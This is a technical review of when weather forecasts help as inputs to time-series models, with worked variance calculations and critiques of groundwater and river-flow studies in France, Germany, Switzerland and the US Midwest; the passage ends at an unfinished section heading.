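Allen's example is the Massachusetts cranberry harvest from 1932 to 1979. A growers' cooperative wanted to forecast the harvest so that it could lease enough storage bins. His model used a time trend, two changes in growing technique, and the temperatures of December, February and July. The temperature forecasts came from a time-series model of past monthly temperatures. The July forecasts failed Ashley's test because their mean squared error, 3.20, exceeded the variance of July temperatures, 2.98.

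The February forecasts passed, with 15.71 against 17.19, a ratio of 0.91. The recorded February temperature lowered the yield model's mean squared error from 57.3 to 49.9, but the forecast temperature raised it to 60.5. This harm is not surprising, because the February slope in the full model was 2.8 times its standard error, which puts the limit at about 0.77, below the forecasts' ratio of 0.91. This check is rough because Allen measured the yield errors on the same 48 years that he used to fit the model. He recommended leaving each month's temperature out until someone had measured it. His forecasts looked months ahead using only past temperatures, so the example is weak evidence about rain forecasts for the next three days.

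Because $m$ and $V$ are both estimated from a limited sample, later work developed formal tests to compare them. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (Lin, Chou and Chou, 2011) develops one test based on the ratio, one based on the difference and a Bayesian version, and applies them to six macroeconomic series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Breitung and Knüppel test one lead time after another until a forecast no longer beats the average. In their data, forecasts of key economic variables were barely informative beyond two to four quarters. Their method needs only past forecasts and outcomes, so a hydrologist could use it to find the lead time at which a rain forecast stops being useful.

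Short records make such tests unreliable. In Breitung and Knüppel's simulations with 200 observations for fitting and 50 forecasts for evaluation, a test meant to wrongly declare a useless forecast informative 5% of the time did so about 11% of the time. They therefore also propose regressing outcomes on forecasts to check whether the two are correlated. For a forecast that is not rational, correlation is a weaker requirement than Ashley's, and it is the relevant one if the forecaster can rescale the forecasts.

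### Learning the slope from forecasts

The poor forecast in the table raised the error variance from 34 to 46.5 because the model applied a slope of 0.5, which it had learned from true values. Suppose the forecaster instead fits the regression to past pairs of weather forecast and target. If the forecast errors are independent of the true weather, the forecast has variance $100+150=250$, and its covariance with the target is $0.5\times100=50$. The least-squares slope is $50/250=0.2$, and the error variance is

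$$34-\frac{50^2}{250}=24.$$

The same poor forecast now improves on the 34 of a model without weather. In general the re-estimated slope is $bV/(V+m)$ and the error variance is

$$\sigma^2+b^2\,\frac{Vm}{V+m}.$$

The last term is always smaller than $b^2V$. As the weather forecast gets worse, the slope shrinks towards zero and the model gradually stops using the input. With enough training data, a bad covariate therefore does harm in this model only if the weights were learned on better data than the model later receives. Re-estimation also improves the result for the fair forecast, from 19 to 16.1, with a slope of 0.36.

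A forecaster can get the same result by correcting the weather forecast and leaving the model alone. Multiplying the poor forecast by 0.4 lowers its mean squared error from 150 to 60, so it passes Ashley's test, and the model's original slope of 0.5 then gives the same error variance of 24. *Beyond Optimal Forecasting* (2006) reaches a related result, that when forecasts are noisy because their parameters were estimated from a small sample, the one with the smallest mean squared error is a version shrunk towards zero.

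A reviewer suggested re-estimation to Allen, who wrote in a footnote that he had not found it in the literature. He expected it to give about the same result as dropping badly forecast variables. In the example, it does better than dropping the variable, which gives 34.

Meteorologists had been using the idea for more than a decade under the name model output statistics (MOS), a regression of local weather observations on the output of a weather model. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland cite Glahn and Lowry's 1972 paper on MOS and call the method the "gold standard" for correcting weather models under ideal circumstances. In the alternative, the perfect prognostic method (perfect prog), the forecaster fits the relationship to observations and then applies it to the weather model's output as if that output were perfect, as the American Meteorological Society's *Perfect prognostic*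 explains. Training DeepAR on recorded rain and running it on forecast rain is perfect prog, while fine-tuning it on archived weather forecasts is the neural equivalent of MOS.

In *Utilizing Reanalysis Data in MOS or Perfect Prog*, Marzban, Sandgathe and Kalnay compared MOS and perfect prog mathematically and expect MOS to have the lower mean squared error. The slides for the same work, *More on MOS, Perfect Prog, and More*, show that at equal lead times the error variance of perfect prog exceeds that of MOS by a squared quantity, so perfect prog can at best match MOS. In the slides' example, the error variances are 46.5 for perfect prog and 24 for MOS. The difference equals the squared difference between the slopes times the variance of the forecast, $(0.5-0.2)^2\times250=22.5$.

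MOS needs an archive of past forecasts, which is usually much shorter than the weather record, so Marzban and colleagues propose using two regressions instead of one. The first relates reanalysis weather to the weather model's output, and the second relates the target to the reanalysis, which covers about 50 years. In the example, the first slope would be 0.4 and the second 0.5, and their product is the MOS slope of 0.2. The longer record makes the second slope more precise. In the calculations by Marzban and colleagues, MOS does better on variance, while the two-step method does better on uncertainty from limited samples.

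The slope also has to match the quality of the weather forecast at each lead time. Jonsson (1994), in *Prediction with a linear regression model and errors in a regressor*, found that when a covariate contains errors, ordinary least squares often gives better predictions than an estimate of the true slope. The slope must be adjusted if the covariate's errors are larger or smaller at prediction time than in the training data.

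Suppose a forecaster learns the slope of 0.36 from next-day weather forecasts with error variance 40, then applies it a week ahead, where the error variance is 150. The target's error variance is then 30.2, which is better than 46.5 but still well above 24. NeuralProphet's default future regressor cannot adjust the slope by lead time because it has one coefficient for all lead times. DeepAR applies the same function at every step, so it would need the lead time as an extra input to learn to give day-7 rain less weight than day-1 rain.

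### Response delay

So far the covariate has acted on the target at once. If the target responds $d$ days after the rain, then

$$y_t=b\,x_{t-d}+\varepsilon_t,$$

and the target at lead time $h$ depends on the rain of day $T+h-d$. For $h\le d$ that day is not after the forecast origin, and a rain gauge has already recorded it. Future rain matters only when $h>d$, and even then the forecaster needs a rain forecast just $h-d$ days ahead.

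Let $m(k)$ be the mean squared error of a rain forecast made $k$ days ahead. Compared with a model that uses only recorded rain, the rain forecast lowers the target's error variance by

$$G(h)=\begin{cases}0 & h\le d,\\ b^2\,[V-m(h-d)] & h>d.\end{cases}$$

In Breitung and Knüppel's example, where $d=1$, the target is predictable only one step ahead if the covariate itself is unpredictable. If rain forecasts beat the average for $K$ days, this limit increases from $d$ to $d+K$.

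If a well responds to rain after 20 days and rain forecasts are useful for 14 days, recorded rain is enough for days 1 to 20 of the 93-day horizon, and rain forecasts help on days 21 to 34. For the remaining 59 days, the forecaster has only the season and any information that remains in past levels. For a well that responds after 100 days, recorded rain is enough for the whole horizon.

In practice the response to one day's rain spreads over several days. If $b_j$ is the effect of rain that fell $j$ days earlier, and both daily rain and forecast errors are independent from day to day, the gains add up:

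$$G(h)=\sum_{k=1}^{h}b_{h-k}^2\,[V-m(k)].$$

In this example, rain has effects of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 on the target after two, three and four days, with $V=100$ and a noise variance of 9 as before. The error of the rain forecast grows by 10 per day ahead, reaching 100 on day 10. The table gives the error variance of the target.

| Lead time (days) | Recorded rain only | With rain forecasts | With true future rain | Gain from rain forecasts |
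|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 9.9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 43 | 13.3 | 9 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 52 | 17.6 | 9 | 34.4 |
| 8 | 52 | 30.5 | 9 | 21.5 |
| 11 | 52 | 43.4 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 14 | 52 | 52 | 9 | 0 |

The gain from rain forecasts rises as more of the response depends on rain that has yet to fall. It peaks on day 5, when the whole response first depends on future rain, and then declines as the forecasts get worse. With perfect foresight, the gain also rises until day 5 but then stays at 43. Averaged over the 14 days, the gain from rain forecasts is 41% of the gain with perfect foresight, and a longer horizon would lower that share.

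### Intervals that are too narrow

A model trained on true weather learns a noise variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3). If its errors are Gaussian, its 90% interval extends 4.9 units on either side of the forecast. When the model instead receives a weather forecast with an error variance of 40, the target's real error variance is 19. A correct 90% interval would extend 7.2 units each way, so the model's interval covers only about 74% of outcomes. If the weather forecast's error variance is 150, coverage falls to about 53%.

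Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models...*, gave formulas for the standard error of a forecast when its future inputs are uncertain. *Effect of regressor forecast error on the variance of regression forecasts* (2000) noted that most business forecasting software still ignored this source of error. The paper recommended estimating the real error variance by making forecasts from many past origins, using forecast inputs, and comparing the results with the outcomes.

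Overconfidence also moves the break-even point. For a Gaussian forecast with standard deviation $s$ whose actual errors have variance $\tau^2$, the expected CRPS is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}-\frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

A calibrated forecast without weather has $s^2=\tau^2=34$ and scores 3.29. The overconfident model, with $s=3$ and $\tau^2=9+0.25m$, scores better than that only if $m$ is below about 84. A weather forecast with an error variance of 90 would therefore pass Ashley's test and lower the squared error, but make the probabilistic forecast worse.

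The usual remedy is to run the forecaster on many weather scenarios, each a complete possible sequence of weather after the origin, such as one run of a weather model from slightly altered starting conditions. The forecaster draws, say, 20 sample paths for each of 50 scenarios, pools the 1,000 paths and computes quantiles from the pool. The variance of the pool is the noise variance within each scenario plus the variance of the mean forecasts across scenarios. If the scenarios spread around the weather forecast with a variance of 40, the pooled variance is $9+0.25\times40=19$, which is the correct value, and the 90% interval covers 90% of outcomes.

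Averaging the scenarios and running the model once would lose their spread, though in a linear model the central forecast would be the same. The scenarios also need to vary as much as the real errors. If their variance is 20 and that of the real errors is 40, coverage rises only from 74% to 84%.

The scenarios must also be centred correctly. For the poor forecast with independent errors, the correct scenarios centre on 0.4 times the forecast and have a variance of 60. Pooling them gives $9+15=24$, the same as re-estimating the slope, but requires no retraining. A forecaster with no weather forecast can use weather from past years as scenarios. This gives 34, no better than leaving the weather out, but the intervals have the correct coverage.

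### Limits of the argument

The derivations assume a linear response. Suppose a stream rises by one unit for every millimetre of rain above 10, and not at all below that. If 0 and 20 millimetres are equally likely, the mean rainfall forecast is 10 millimetres, so the model predicts no rise, although the expected rise is 5 units. Running the model on both scenarios and averaging the results gives the correct mean. Climatology does no harm in the linear case, but here it makes the model underpredict every wet season because its daily averages never exceed 10 millimetres.

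In the linear model, an error of $u$ in the covariate moves the forecast by exactly $bu$. In a neural network, the size of the harm from such an error is hard to predict. *Exogenous Dropout* (2026) reviews recent networks designed for covariates and finds none with a built-in limit on how far the covariates can move the forecast, so a corrupted input can in principle move it arbitrarily far.

The comparison with $V$ also assumes that the target's history contains no information about the future covariate. But temperature, for example, persists from day to day, so recent electricity loads partly predict tomorrow's temperature. If the history accounts for 40% of the covariate's variance, the break-even point falls from 100 to 60, and a weather forecast with an error variance of 70 no longer improves predictions at the old slope.

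Rainfall forecast errors that persist from day to day increase the target's error variance more than independent errors do. If a target responds to three days of rain with a weight of 0.3 each, and each day's rainfall forecast has an error variance of 40, independent errors add 10.8 to the target's error variance. If the weather forecast misplaces a whole wet spell and all three errors are identical, they add 32.4.

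All the formulas also assume that the future resembles the training period. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* examines abrupt shifts in the average or the persistence of the covariates. When such a shift comes after the forecast origin and the forecaster has to predict the covariates, the shift causes most of the error, and the choice of covariates hardly matters. In the simulations, models given the true future values of the shifted covariates could halve the squared error of a simple autoregression, while models given forecast values had roughly the same error as the autoregression. For a well, a drought outside the range of the record would be such a shift.

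Finally, squared error does not always measure what a user cares about. Suppose 40 millimetres of rain fall on day 3 and the weather forecast puts them on day 4. The forecast is wrong on both days, and its squared errors sum to 3,200. A forecast of no rain is wrong only on day 3, so its squared errors sum to 1,600. By Ashley's criterion the no-rain forecast is the better input, but a flood warning service would rather have the one that predicts the rain a day late.

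## Groundwater models compared with and without rainfall and evapotranspiration

Mbouopda and colleagues describe using the average weather for each calendar day as an input for their French wells. Some forecasts changed a great deal, although such averages should change nothing in a linear model that already includes the seasons. Adding rainfall moved one neural network from the worst score in its group to the best in the study, and it made two tree-based models significantly worse.

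BRGM, the French geological survey, keeps records for about 20,000 measuring points. Mbouopda and colleagues chose 1,026 with fewer than 50 missing days between January 2015 and January 2021, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. They took daily rainfall and evapotranspiration at each well's location from the ERA5 reanalysis. Much of a well's water fell as rain elsewhere in the area that feeds it, but at ERA5's resolution of roughly 25 kilometres the two places usually have similar rain.

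The study compares nine forecasters. Four are general regression methods run as local models, meaning each was fitted to each well separately: linear regression, support vector regression (which fits smooth nonlinear curves), random forest (an average of many decision trees) and XGBoost (a sequence of trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). They use a fixed window of past days, and windows of 100 or 110 days worked best. Prophet is also a local model, while DeepAR and NeuralProphet each ran as both a local and a global model.

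Mbouopda and colleagues ran each forecaster with past levels only, with rainfall, with evapotranspiration, and with both. They scored the resulting 36 configurations by RMSSE on a single held-out 93-day period, then compared them in pairs to test whether one had consistently lower errors than the other across the wells.

### Results by model

| Forecaster | Effect of adding covariates |
|---|---|
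| Linear regression | Slightly better with evapotranspiration alone (not significant), worse with rainfall |
| Support vector regression | Little change |
| Random forest | Significantly worse with rainfall or with both |
| XGBoost | Significantly worse |
| DeepAR, local | Slightly worse (not significant) |
| DeepAR, global | Significantly better with either covariate, but not with both |
| Prophet | Slightly better (not significant) |
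| NeuralProphet, local | Significantly better |
| NeuralProphet, global | From worst in the Prophet group to best overall, with rainfall alone |

Without covariates, linear regression had the lowest errors, and Prophet significantly beat both versions of NeuralProphet. With covariates, the global NeuralProphet beat all the other forecasters, and it did significantly better with rainfall than with evapotranspiration.

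Mbouopda and colleagues report ranks, statistical significance and box plots, but no average errors. With 1,026 wells, even a small difference can be statistically significant. In a simple sign test at the 5% level, a model would be significantly better than another if it outperformed it on 545 wells, or 53%.

Some of the models that improved had also performed poorly without covariates. Global DeepAR improved significantly with rainfall, but only matched XGBoost with both covariates, one of the worst regression configurations. Local DeepAR beat global DeepAR whatever the inputs. The abstract's recommendation of a global model with past levels and rainfall is based only on NeuralProphet.

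NeuralProphet's default settings leave out autoregression, which may explain part of its improvement when covariates are added. Mbouopda and colleagues used default settings throughout and do not specify whether they switched autoregression on. If they did not, the global model without covariates had one trend and one seasonal curve for all 1,026 wells, at most rescaled for each well. A slow chalk well and a gravel well beside a river would then get forecasts of the same shape. Rainfall would be the only input that differed between them, so adding it could improve the forecast just by distinguishing the wells.

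That explanation cannot account for the significant improvement in the local version, which has its own curves for each well. The likely source of that improvement depends on what weather data the researchers supplied for the period after the forecast origin.

### The weather after the forecast origin

Mbouopda and colleagues describe the covariates in three ways. In the formal task definition, they treat rainfall and evapotranspiration as known beyond the forecast date. A few lines later, they fill in the future values with daily means of past years. When describing the experiments, they call the covariates "historic" rain and evapotranspiration.

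The paper does not specify whether the researchers used the weather data in NeuralProphet as future regressors or as lagged regressors, which need no values after the forecast origin. The forecasting strategy for the four regression methods is also unclear, because one passage describes a recursive forecast and another describes a direct one.

The gain could therefore come from advance knowledge of that autumn's weather, from rain that fell before the origin, or from a better estimate of the trend and seasons during training. Rainfall helped the global NeuralProphet significantly more than evapotranspiration did. Evapotranspiration follows the seasons closely, while rainfall varies much more from year to year, so the two should have helped about equally if the gain came from a better estimate of the seasons. The difference suggests that the model benefited from information about actual rain,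 before or after the origin. This evidence is weak, because evapotranspiration helped linear regression more than rainfall did.

The covariates may have harmed the tree models because the trees learned from real storms but forecast from daily means. A tree may have a branch for days with more than 15 millimetres of rain, which daily means almost never reach, so the forecast would almost never use that branch. Overfitting is another possible cause. With a 100-day window, adding both covariates raises the number of inputs from 100 to 300, while each well provides fewer than 2,000 training windows, nearly all of which overlap.

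Mbouopda and colleagues have published their scripts and result files, so another group could settle the question with fairly little work. It would need to switch on autoregression in the global NeuralProphet and run it with recorded weather, with daily means, and with no weather after the forecast origin.

### One autumn in France

The stated test period runs from 15 October 2021 to 15 January 2022, although the data end in January 2021. The same dates a year earlier fall within the data and also cover 93 days, so the years are probably misprints.

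The single test period is a more serious problem. All 1,026 wells experienced the same autumn, and a wet December in northern France raises water levels in hundreds of them at once. The significance tests treat the wells as independent. They can show that rainfall inputs improved forecasts across many wells that autumn, but not that they would do so in other autumns.

The test period favours rainfall as an input because it covers the months when aquifers start to refill, when rain matters most and evapotranspiration is low. Managers assess drought risk in late spring, after the winter refilling. Mbouopda and colleagues note that rain affects groundwater less in dry periods, so testing forecasts from May to August might give a different ranking.

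They also did not tune any of the models, because tuning for 1,026 wells would have taken too much computing time. They argue that untuned results measure how well each method works out of the box, which is fair to measure. But skipping tuning puts the neural networks at a disadvantage against linear regression, which has almost nothing to tune.

RMSSE scores only a single value per day from the full distribution that DeepAR produces, so rainfall could have made DeepAR's intervals better or worse without changing its RMSSE. The largest French comparison therefore provides no evidence on whether covariates improve probabilistic forecasts.

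### Past levels and weather as substitutes

The largest study of German wells shows how much information past levels already contain. In *Towards a global spatial machine learning model for seasonal groundwater level predictions*, Kunz, Schulz and colleagues (2025) forecast weekly levels at 5,288 wells up to 12 weeks ahead with two global networks: TFT, which combines an LSTM with attention, and N-HiTS, which forecasts slow and fast changes separately and adds them up. Both networks received the recorded rainfall, temperature and humidity for the 12 weeks being forecast, so the test assumes perfect foresight of the weather.

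One week ahead, repeating the last measured level gave a median NSE of 0.91 across the wells, compared with 0.91 for TFT and 0.92 for N-HiTS. The networks beat this baseline by at least 0.1 in only 8–10% of wells, mostly those whose levels change often and quickly. At 12 weeks, the median NSE was 0.50 for N-HiTS and 0.34 for TFT.

Kunz and colleagues also trained TFT on weather without past levels, and it did much worse. They did not train it on past levels without weather, so they could not measure how much the weather contributed. Even with perfect foresight of the weather, the best model had an NSE below zero at 12 weeks for about 15% of the wells, so a better weather forecast would not have solved the problem there. The researchers suspect human influences such as water withdrawals, which none of their inputs describe. One of the poorly forecast regions is a lignite mining area in eastern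 Germany, where pumping has lowered the water table by up to 70 metres.

Kunz and colleagues scored the forecast intervals, which the French study did not do. Their interval score adds the width of the 80% interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it, and lower is better. They ran each network with and without static covariates such as rock type, soil and elevation. For N-HiTS at 12 weeks, the static covariates raised the median NSE by 0.03 but worsened the interval score from 3.68 to 3.89. The researchers' explanation is that wells with the same recorded rock and soil can behave quite differently, so the network widens its intervals to cover all of them. A covariate can evidently improve the central forecast while making the intervals worse, and a point score alone would not show this.

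Weather inputs alone can be enough to predict groundwater levels accurately at some wells. Kunz and colleagues cite two earlier German studies that reached median NSEs of 0.81 and 0.82 without using past levels. Those studies covered at most 118 wells, which the researchers had selected because climate largely controls their levels.

At three wells in Piedmont, Italy, new groundwater data come out only every six months, so a model that needs last week's level would be unusable. *Time Distributed Deep Learning Models for Purely Exogenous Forecasting* (Salis, Atto and colleagues, 2024) therefore predicts the weekly water table there using only maps of rainfall and temperature from the previous two years. The correlation between predictions and measurements averaged 0.93 for one of its two networks and 0.96 for the other. *Pure and physics-guided deep learning approaches for spatio-temporal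 groundwater level prediction* (2026) describes models that combine past levels with a sequence of weather maps. The maps run up to the time being predicted, so the last one is later than the latest level in the input, and a real forecast would have to estimate it.

### Linear regression against deep networks

Linear regression beat every other model in the French study when all of them used past levels alone. It also did well in *Rethinking deep learning* (Nie, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which predicted terrestrial water storage, the total of groundwater, soil moisture, surface water and snow, in 515 river basins. The models in this second study received no past storage values, partly because the satellite data arrive about three months late. Their inputs were 12 months of rainfall, temperature, leaf area and surface soil moisture, with no weather for the months being forecast.

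Nie and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression to each basin and trained an LSTM and a TFT on all basins together. The linear regression was the most accurate up to three months ahead. Beyond that, the TFT did better, and the LSTM was the least accurate overall. The researchers attribute the TFT's steadier performance to its ability to weight past months differently depending on the situation, whereas a linear regression's weights are fixed.

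A shortage of data is probably part of the explanation as well. Each linear regression has 60 inputs: 48 for the weather and land surface, 11 for the calendar month and one for the trend. The training period from 2003 to 2015 has only about 145 usable months per basin. When Nie and colleagues extended the window to 18 months, the number of inputs rose to 84 and the regression became significantly worse. The performance of the deep networks changed little with longer windows.

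A single linear regression for all basins performed worst in their main comparison of models estimating the current month's storage. The fitted weights varied so much between basins that no common set worked. Mbouopda and colleagues left training a global linear regression for later work, and this result suggests that it would have performed poorly, at least without some way to let the weights differ between wells.

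The water storage values come from a simulation of the land surface that uses the same rainfall and temperature series as the forecasting models, which makes the weather look more informative than it would be for measured levels. All the models did worse on a second version of the data, which corrects the simulation with satellite observations and so includes more of the effects of pumping and irrigation.

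At very short lead times, the comparison depends heavily on how a study defines the target. Klančič and Kenda (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for Groundwater Level Forecasting*, predicted daily changes in level at two stations in Ljubljana, Slovenia, one to five days ahead. For the change one day ahead, Chronos, a pretrained model that used no weather data, had an R² of 0.725 (R² has the same formula as the NSE). When the researchers scored the level itself, the same forecasts got 0.998, because tomorrow's level is almost the same as today's.

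| Model | Weather inputs | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | yes | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | yes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Gradient boosting | yes | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| N-BEATS | no | 0.74 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| PatchTST | no | 0.72 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Chronos | no | 0.73 | 0.18 | −0.09 |

Klančič and Kenda conclude that simple models with weather inputs beat sophisticated models without them. But they ran no model both with and without weather, so their table can't separate the effect of the inputs from that of the architecture. Still, the models without weather start close to the others in skill and have none left by day 5, as one would expect if the changes on days 3 to 5 depend on rain that had not yet fallen when the forecast was made.

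Linear regression's score drops only from 0.792 to 0.780, which is harder to believe as a measure of real forecasting performance. The weather inputs include rainfall forecasts, but the researchers do not identify their source. Real rainfall forecasts get noticeably worse between day 1 and day 5, and errors in the groundwater level forecasts should grow with them. The small drop suggests that the "forecasts" were close to the weather that actually occurred.

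### Soil sensors in place of rain gauges

Rain has to pass through the vadose zone, the unsaturated ground above the water table, before it reaches the groundwater, so readings from a sensor deep in the soil might be a better covariate than rainfall. Galdelli, Fronzi and colleagues (2025), in *Groundwater level forecasting using data-driven models and vadose zone*, tested this at one shallow well near Ancona in central Italy. They compared rainfall and air temperature with soil moisture, soil temperature and electrical conductivity measured at three depths.

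The study's four models were NeuralProphet, Prophet, ARIMA (a linear model of a series' own past) and SARIMAX, which adds seasonal terms and covariates to ARIMA. The table gives the mean absolute error in metres.

| Model | Rain and air temperature | Soil at 0.6 m | Soil at 0.9 m | Soil at 1.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.63 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| SARIMAX | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Prophet | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
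| NeuralProphet | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

NeuralProphet's error was 43% lower with the deepest sensor than with rain and air temperature, and its NSE rose from −0.13 to 0.52. Galdelli and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves with depth for all models, but SARIMAX's error was lowest with rain and air temperature.

The ARIMA row is a bigger problem. Galdelli and colleagues explain that ARIMA uses only past groundwater levels, so its error should be identical in all four columns, but it ranges from 0.73 to 1.63 metres. Something other than the covariates must have changed between the runs, perhaps the test days or the fitted settings. NeuralProphet's improvement of 0.20 metres is much smaller than this unexplained variation, so it is weak evidence that the soil sensor data improve forecasts.

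The researchers also argue against using rainfall because its correlation with the groundwater level was only 0.033, but that figure compares each day's rain with the same day's level. The level reflects rain accumulated over weeks or months, so a same-day correlation near zero is normal even for a well that depends entirely on rain. A fairer comparison would use rain totals over the previous 30 or 60 days. Every NeuralProphet run included covariates, so the experiment cannot show whether rain and air temperature improved the forecasts.

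Prophet accepts an outside series only if the user supplies its values for the days being forecast. An operator would therefore have to forecast the soil moisture at 1.7 metres, which is not much easier than forecasting the water table. The sensor's readings up to the forecast date could be valuable as a past covariate, because water at that depth today will reach the water table later. Measuring this benefit would take more than the roughly 18 months of data available for fitting the models.

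### Seasonal averages against real weather forecasts

The clearest evidence on what inputs to supply after the forecast origin comes from a study without neural networks. In *An ensemble groundwater prediction (EGP) system to forecast groundwater levels*, Collenteur, Bogner and colleagues (2025) forecast levels in six Swiss wells up to 32 days ahead. Their model first calculates how much water drains from the soil towards the aquifer, allowing for evaporation and snowmelt. It then spreads the effect of each day's water over the following days using a response curve fitted to each well, similar to the weights $b_j$ in the theory section.

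The model uses past groundwater levels to correct its forecast. If its last value before the forecast origin was 0.10 metres too low, it adds part of that error to the forecast, and less of it at longer lead times. With a decay time of 20 days, the correction is 0.06 metres after 10 days and 0.02 metres after 32 days.

Collenteur and colleagues ran the same model with two kinds of weather input after the forecast origin, climatology from the past 30 years and a set of 51 ECMWF weather scenarios as issued at the time. Two simpler forecasts used no weather, one repeating the last level and the other extrapolating recent levels with an autoregressive model. The evaluation covers 875 forecast origins between 2012 and 2023 and uses the CRPS.

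The climatology version beat the autoregressive model at most wells and lead times. It had no information about the coming month's weather, so most of its advantage must come from past rain and a better description of how the well responds. Mbouopda and colleagues could have obtained this kind of gain with daily means, provided their models also received rainfall data from before the forecast origin.

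The benefit of real weather forecasts depended on the well's memory, which Collenteur and colleagues measure as the number of days until the correlation between past and present levels falls to 0.9. At Gossau and Trub, where the memory is 7 days, the weather forecasts improved the CRPS from a few days ahead onwards. At Kestenholz, with 45 days, they helped only at longer lead times. At Volketswil, with 61 days, they made no difference, because nearly all the water that would affect the level in the next month had already fallen. The paper is inconsistent about Lamone, with 13 days, listing it in one passage among the wells where the forecasts helped and in another among those where they added little.

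Groundwater at Davos has the shortest memory, 5 days, so it should have gained the most from weather forecasts, but they did not improve on climatology there. Davos has 94 days of snow a year, and the original forecasts have a resolution of about 30 kilometres, too coarse for an Alpine valley even after the researchers refined them to 2 kilometres. In terms of Ashley's criterion, the groundwater level at Davos responds strongly to the weather, but the weather forecasts are too poor to use.

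In the forecasts that Collenteur and colleagues examine in detail, the weather inputs also mattered more in spring and summer, when levels were rising, than in autumn and winter, when levels were falling and the well's past levels had the most influence. A French test that covers one autumn and early winter could easily miss such seasonal variation.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of the ECMWF weather forecasts. In a soil model, the light daily rain of climatology can evaporate before it reaches the aquifer, so the climatology version may underestimate how much water arrives. Part of the forecasts' benefit may therefore come simply from including realistic storms. Running the model on the recorded weather of each past year would be a stronger baseline. Collenteur and colleagues also chose wells unaffected by pumping and rivers, so forecasts for managed aquifers would probably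 gain less from weather inputs.

These results suggest using weather forecasts for as long as they have skill and past weather statistics after that. CWRA's *Real-Time Groundwater Level Forecasting Using Deep Learning applied in British Columbia* (2026), a webinar announcement, describes a similar operational system for the province's observation wells. Its neural network uses weather forecasts for the first 16 days, along with historical climate statistics, to produce probabilistic forecasts of groundwater levels 7 to 90 days ahead.

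## River and canal forecasts with and without the true future rainfall

A river can rise within hours of a storm, so a river forecast three days ahead usually depends more than a groundwater forecast does on rain that has not yet fallen. To measure this dependence, researchers score a model that receives the rain that actually fell after the forecast origin, then score it again without that rain. No forecast can be more accurate than the true rainfall, so the difference between the two scores is an upper bound on what a rain forecast could add to that model. If the difference is small, better rain forecasts would not help the model much. If it is large, a real forecast might still capture most of the gain or none of it.

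The bound applies only to the model tested. A network that uses future rainfall poorly loses little accuracy without it, even on a river where future rainfall matters a great deal.

The result also depends on how researchers remove future rain. They can retrain the model without it, so that the model learns to get as much as it can from past rain and flow. Or they can keep the trained model and set future rain to zero, which is equivalent to giving it a confident forecast of dry weather. During a storm, the model will then predict that the river is about to fall, so zeroing tends to exaggerate the value of future rain.

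### Two Midwestern river basins

*HydroGAT* (Sarkar, Hakimi and colleagues, 2025) forecasts hourly river flow 72 hours ahead in the Des Moines and Cedar river basins in the US Midwest. The network divides each basin into 4-kilometre grid cells and links them in the direction water flows. It receives the last 72 hours of rain in every cell and of flow at the gauges, 33 in the Des Moines basin and 18 in the Cedar basin. Future rain enters through a separate branch, which joins the rest of the network just before the output.

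The researchers describe this input as a real-time rainfall forecast, but they name no archive of forecasts. The only rainfall data they list is Stage IV, an hourly map of past rain that US weather agencies compile from radar and rain gauges. The input was therefore almost certainly the observed rain, which means the test assumes perfect knowledge of future rainfall.

Without the future rain, the mean NSE in the Des Moines basin fell by 1 percentage point and the KGE by more than 3. The average bias went from −5.2% to +6.1%. In the Cedar basin, nothing changed significantly.

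Sarkar and colleagues attribute the difference to how fast each river responds to rain. During rain events, they correlated each hour's rain with the flow up to 72 hours later. In the Des Moines basin, the correlation reached 0.15 to 0.16 within a day. In the Cedar basin, it started at about 0.07 and rose to 0.18 only after several days. Most of the water that will pass the Cedar gauges in the next three days has therefore already fallen when the forecast is made, and is already in the model's past rain input. This agrees with the response-delay formula.

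The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in flow. When the researchers extended the forecast to five days, the Cedar NSE fell from about 0.93 at 12 hours to below 0.70 at 120 hours, while the Des Moines NSE fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. In a slow river, much of the flow on day 5 comes from rain that fell in the first days of the forecast. If the model received that rainfall as input, as in the main experiment, it used the data poorly.

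One possible reason is that the future rain bypasses the part of HydroGAT that passes information downstream. Each gauge seems to receive only the future rain of its own cell, though the description does not settle this. If so, the model cannot account for a storm that will hit the upper basin tomorrow, and the test would underestimate the value of future rain in both basins.

The scoring may also hide some of the effect of future rainfall. Sarkar and colleagues issue a new forecast every hour and score the average of all forecasts for a given hour, which mixes lead times from 1 to 72 hours. Future rain cannot matter much in the first few hours, so an average loss of 1 point could mean a larger loss on the third day.

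The researchers also used shorter training runs for the removal tests. Judging by the scores they report for another test in the same series, these runs reached an NSE of about 0.95 in the Des Moines basin and 0.89 in the Cedar basin, against 0.97 for both in the main results. The fully trained Des Moines model had a bias of +4.7%, so shortening the training shifted the bias almost as much as removing the rain did. Without repeated runs, a change of 1 point in NSE is hard to distinguish from chance variation between runs.

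If the loss is real, it is not negligible, because a fall in NSE from 0.95 to 0.94 means that the squared error rises by a fifth. NSE is also a poor measure of how well a model forecasts floods. *Hapi* (2026), a study of a river model for the continental United States, added random errors to the future rainfall, and the NSE at 48 hours fell only from 0.990 to 0.987. But the F1 score for floods of a size expected once in 100 years, which combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of floods that the model caught, fell from 0.269 to 0.039.

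*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) found a larger role for future weather in a model of central European rivers that uses ECMWF weather forecasts, not observed weather. Removing the forecasts hurt the model more than removing any other input, though it still had skill from the state of the rivers and soils at the forecast origin.

### Wrong rain and missing rain

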